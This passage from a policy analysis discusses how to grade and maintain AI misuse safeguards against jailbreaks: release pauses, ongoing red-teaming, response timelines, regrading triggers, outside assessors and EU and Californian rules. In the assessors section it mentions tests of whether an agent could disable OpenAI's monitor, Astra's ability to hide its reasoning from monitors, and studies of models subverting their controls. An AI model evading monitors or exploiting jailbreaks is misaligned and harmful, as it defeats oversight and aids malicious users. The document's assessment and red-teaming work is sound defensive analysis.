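On 30 November 2026, Anthropic made a more restrictive choice, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic's chief executive announced it in an essay (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) that mainly proposes principles for legislation and presents the company's own measures as first steps towards them.

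Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei may extend that delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The January checkpoint applies to training, and the release pause could end earlier or later.

OpenAI supported its release with a long system card, while Anthropic explained its pause in an essay. Some difference in evidence is reasonable, because a mistaken pause mostly hurts the company and its customers, while a mistaken release can harm people who never used the model. But outsiders can't tell when Anthropic's condition for ending the pause, "until the filters improve," has been met unless Anthropic attaches a measurement to it. A testable version might require that a skilled group would have to spend at least 10% of its budget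 to get harmful help, whichever public route it used, with an outside red team confirming the result.

An assessor should also ask about the models Anthropic has already released, because pausing new releases doesn't fix the filters on existing models. If the filters are too weak only for a more capable next model, the current grades may still be sound. But if red-teamers have found weaknesses in the filters themselves, Anthropic should reassess the grades of its existing models too.

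### Test, keep testing, correct in time

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies for keeping risk below its threshold, T.

1. Test before release. The developer estimates the risk and doesn't deploy the model if the estimate is above T.
2. Keep testing. The red team continues for months after release, watches the internet for new jailbreaks, and may buy them on black markets with a novice's budget.
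3. Correct within a set time. If the tests predict that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The second policy matters because many more people try to break a model after release than before. Most of them mean no harm, but a jailbreak they share also helps malicious users.

Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, then used a simulation to check whether it was short enough. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. They ran the simulation many times and recorded how often attempts succeeded.

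With their example figures, risk takes three months to cross T after the jailbreak appears, because a novice needs a long time to carry out the project even with an unprotected model. A developer that responds within a month therefore has time to spare, and can still restrict access if it has no defence against the new jailbreak.

The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model is as helpful as an unprotected one.
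- How fast a novice progresses depends only on how far they have already got and which assistant they have.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when.

The first is cautious, since many jailbreaks make a model less capable. The last could understate the risk, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. Suppose T is 100 expected deaths a year, and risk starts at 40 and rises by 20 a month after the jailbreak appears, reaching T after three months. If publicity made risk rise twice as fast, it would reach T in about six weeks. A developer that needed a month for repairs would then have only about two weeks to notice the problem.

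The time a developer needs to notice the danger is easy to overlook. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month deadline starts when the developer's tests reveal the danger, so the developer in the original example has up to two months to find out. If a small group keeps the jailbreak secret, the developer may take longer, but risk should also rise more slowly because fewer people are using it.

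Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. An assessor can turn this into a test by holding back one of the red team's jailbreaks, reporting it later through the normal channel, and timing how long the jailbreak takes to stop working on every route. The engineers who fix it shouldn't know that the report is a drill.

### Harms that a month can't stop

One month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days.

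| Harm | Likely time from harmful help to damage | Value of a repair within one month |
|---|---|---|
| A novice's biological project | Months | High, if the developer notices early |
| An attack using a newly found software flaw | Days | Low for the first victims |
| Theft of data with a stolen login | Hours | Almost none for that victim |
| Publication of a dangerous protocol | None, once the model has answered | None for that protocol |

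The browser test puts Astra in the second row. Astra needed 41 hours in total, so an attacker with a jailbreak and similar computing power might have a working attack within two days. A worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) could then reach many other systems before anyone retrained a filter.

For fast harms, a developer needs responses that take minutes or hours. It could prepare a stricter setting for the whole service and decide in advance who may switch it on, including at night. It could also have monitors stop suspicious tasks automatically. They have more chance to stop a long attack. In the browser test, Astra worked for more than a day and could use up to 64 subagents, which is unusual for most customers. For the last row of the table, however, the only protection is to prevent the model from giving the answer, because nobody can take it back after publication.

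### Events that should reopen a grade

| Event | What the assessor should redo |
|---|---|
| A new jailbreak | Try it on every route and recalculate the cheapest one |
| A more capable model | Repeat the capability tests, then test the whole stack |
| A new way to reach the model | Update the list of routes and check which layers are active |
| A change in account prices | Recalculate the cost of replacing banned accounts |
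| A missed case of misuse | Find the step that failed and search for similar accounts |

A single event can change a grade by more than one level. In the earlier example, a lone novice had 250 hours and needed 300, which gave level 3. Suppose somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, and the novice now needs 5 hours to open the first account, 10 to learn the jailbreak, and 5 to replace accounts. The total falls to 20 hours, or 8% of the novice's budget, and the grade drops to level 1 that day.

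Cheaper accounts can lower the grade without any new jailbreak. If sellers cut replacement time from 60 hours to 5, the novice would need 245 hours, and the level would fall to 2. The assessor can discover this by checking prices regularly, without another red-team exercise. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice, so a falling jailbreak price is also a reason to retest.

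New models and products can arrive within weeks. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after launching Astra, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card. It gave them GPT-5.6's safeguards rather than Astra's. In the fixed test of high-risk biological jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of requests, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. OpenAI rated both new models below Critical for cybersecurity, so they may not need Astra's full protection. But a grade for Astra doesn't apply to them, even though they belong to the same family. A week later OpenAI added dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Testers already know Astra, but an agent that works continuously gives attackers a new route that monitors need to cover.

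After a missed case of misuse, the assessor should trace the account through logging, scoring, review and enforcement, then add a similar case to the planted-account tests. The developer should search its older records for others who used the same method, and should do so at once if it keeps conversations for only 30 days.

A grade also needs an expiry date, because these events lead to a review only if somebody notices them. Six months seems a reasonable maximum for a leading model, and a shorter period makes sense for fast cyber harms.

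### Outside assessors

A developer that grades its own safeguards has an interest in a good result. Outsiders can check the grade, but many of the best-known arrangements for outside review cover something other than misuse.

The UK's AI Security Institute covers misuse most directly, since its red team tries to jailbreak developers' safeguards. But for Astra's system card, it measured abilities that could help the model hide its intentions from monitors. In one test, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had limited time, did not complete its tests on agents, and did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. These tests provide little evidence about whether a human attacker could get past the misuse filters.

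In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who work inside the company with access that ordinary testers lack. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives the purpose as independently evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, but two of the assessors have published narrower scopes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

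*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They read internal code and monitor settings, interviewed about a dozen staff, and wrote a 61-page report for the company. They estimated how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and examined whether an agent could disable the monitor. A misuse assessor needs the same access to find unmonitored routes, but would look for routes that human attackers could use.

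Six METR staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, according to the company's October 2026 *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic used internal data to examine how quickly AI was accelerating the company's research. It did not test filters, identity checks or bans.

| Assessor | Misuse safeguards | Alignment or internal matters |
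|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tries to jailbreak them | Measured Astra's ability to hide its reasoning |
| Private red-teaming firms hired by OpenAI | Tried to jailbreak Astra | Outside their jailbreak tests |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Outside the published scope | Attempts by models to subvert controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Outside the published scope | Quality of internal alignment tests |
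| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Outside the exercise | Monitoring of internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic | Not the subject of its November assessment | Acceleration of AI research |

The assessors with the deepest access have mostly studied alignment and internal monitoring, while those who test misuse safeguards have mostly worked from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model. The argument applies equally to misuse, because an embedded assessor could watch the review queue and run tests with planted accounts.

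Access alone doesn't guarantee independence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks it falls short of that pledge, but welcomes the choice of credible partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every outside assessor of misuse safeguards should ask for the same right, so that readers can distinguish layers that passed from layers nobody was allowed to test.

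### What the law requires

According to Bengio and colleagues, the few governance frameworks that governments and international organisations had set up by late 2025 focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. Two of the most important are the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025.

The EU code is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. A developer that signs it agrees to decide what level of risk is acceptable, evaluate its models, and use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies the release.

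The code also requires repeated assessment. The developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. A serious new jailbreak could provide such grounds. For its most capable models, the developer must generally update the report at least every six months. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none.

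SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, judge whether their safeguards are adequate before deployment, and use third parties to test those safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards or require outside testing.

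California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A newly published jailbreak would not normally qualify by itself, so a developer could comply with the rule without reporting a jailbreak that had lowered its grade against novices from 3 to 1.

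Neither text requires a separate result for each class of adversary, but a developer could still use such results as evidence in its EU report or describe the method in its Californian framework. Amodei wants US legislation to go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The value of such a law against misuse would depend on whether it gave those evaluators the right to examine filters, vetting and enforcement as well as the model's alignment.
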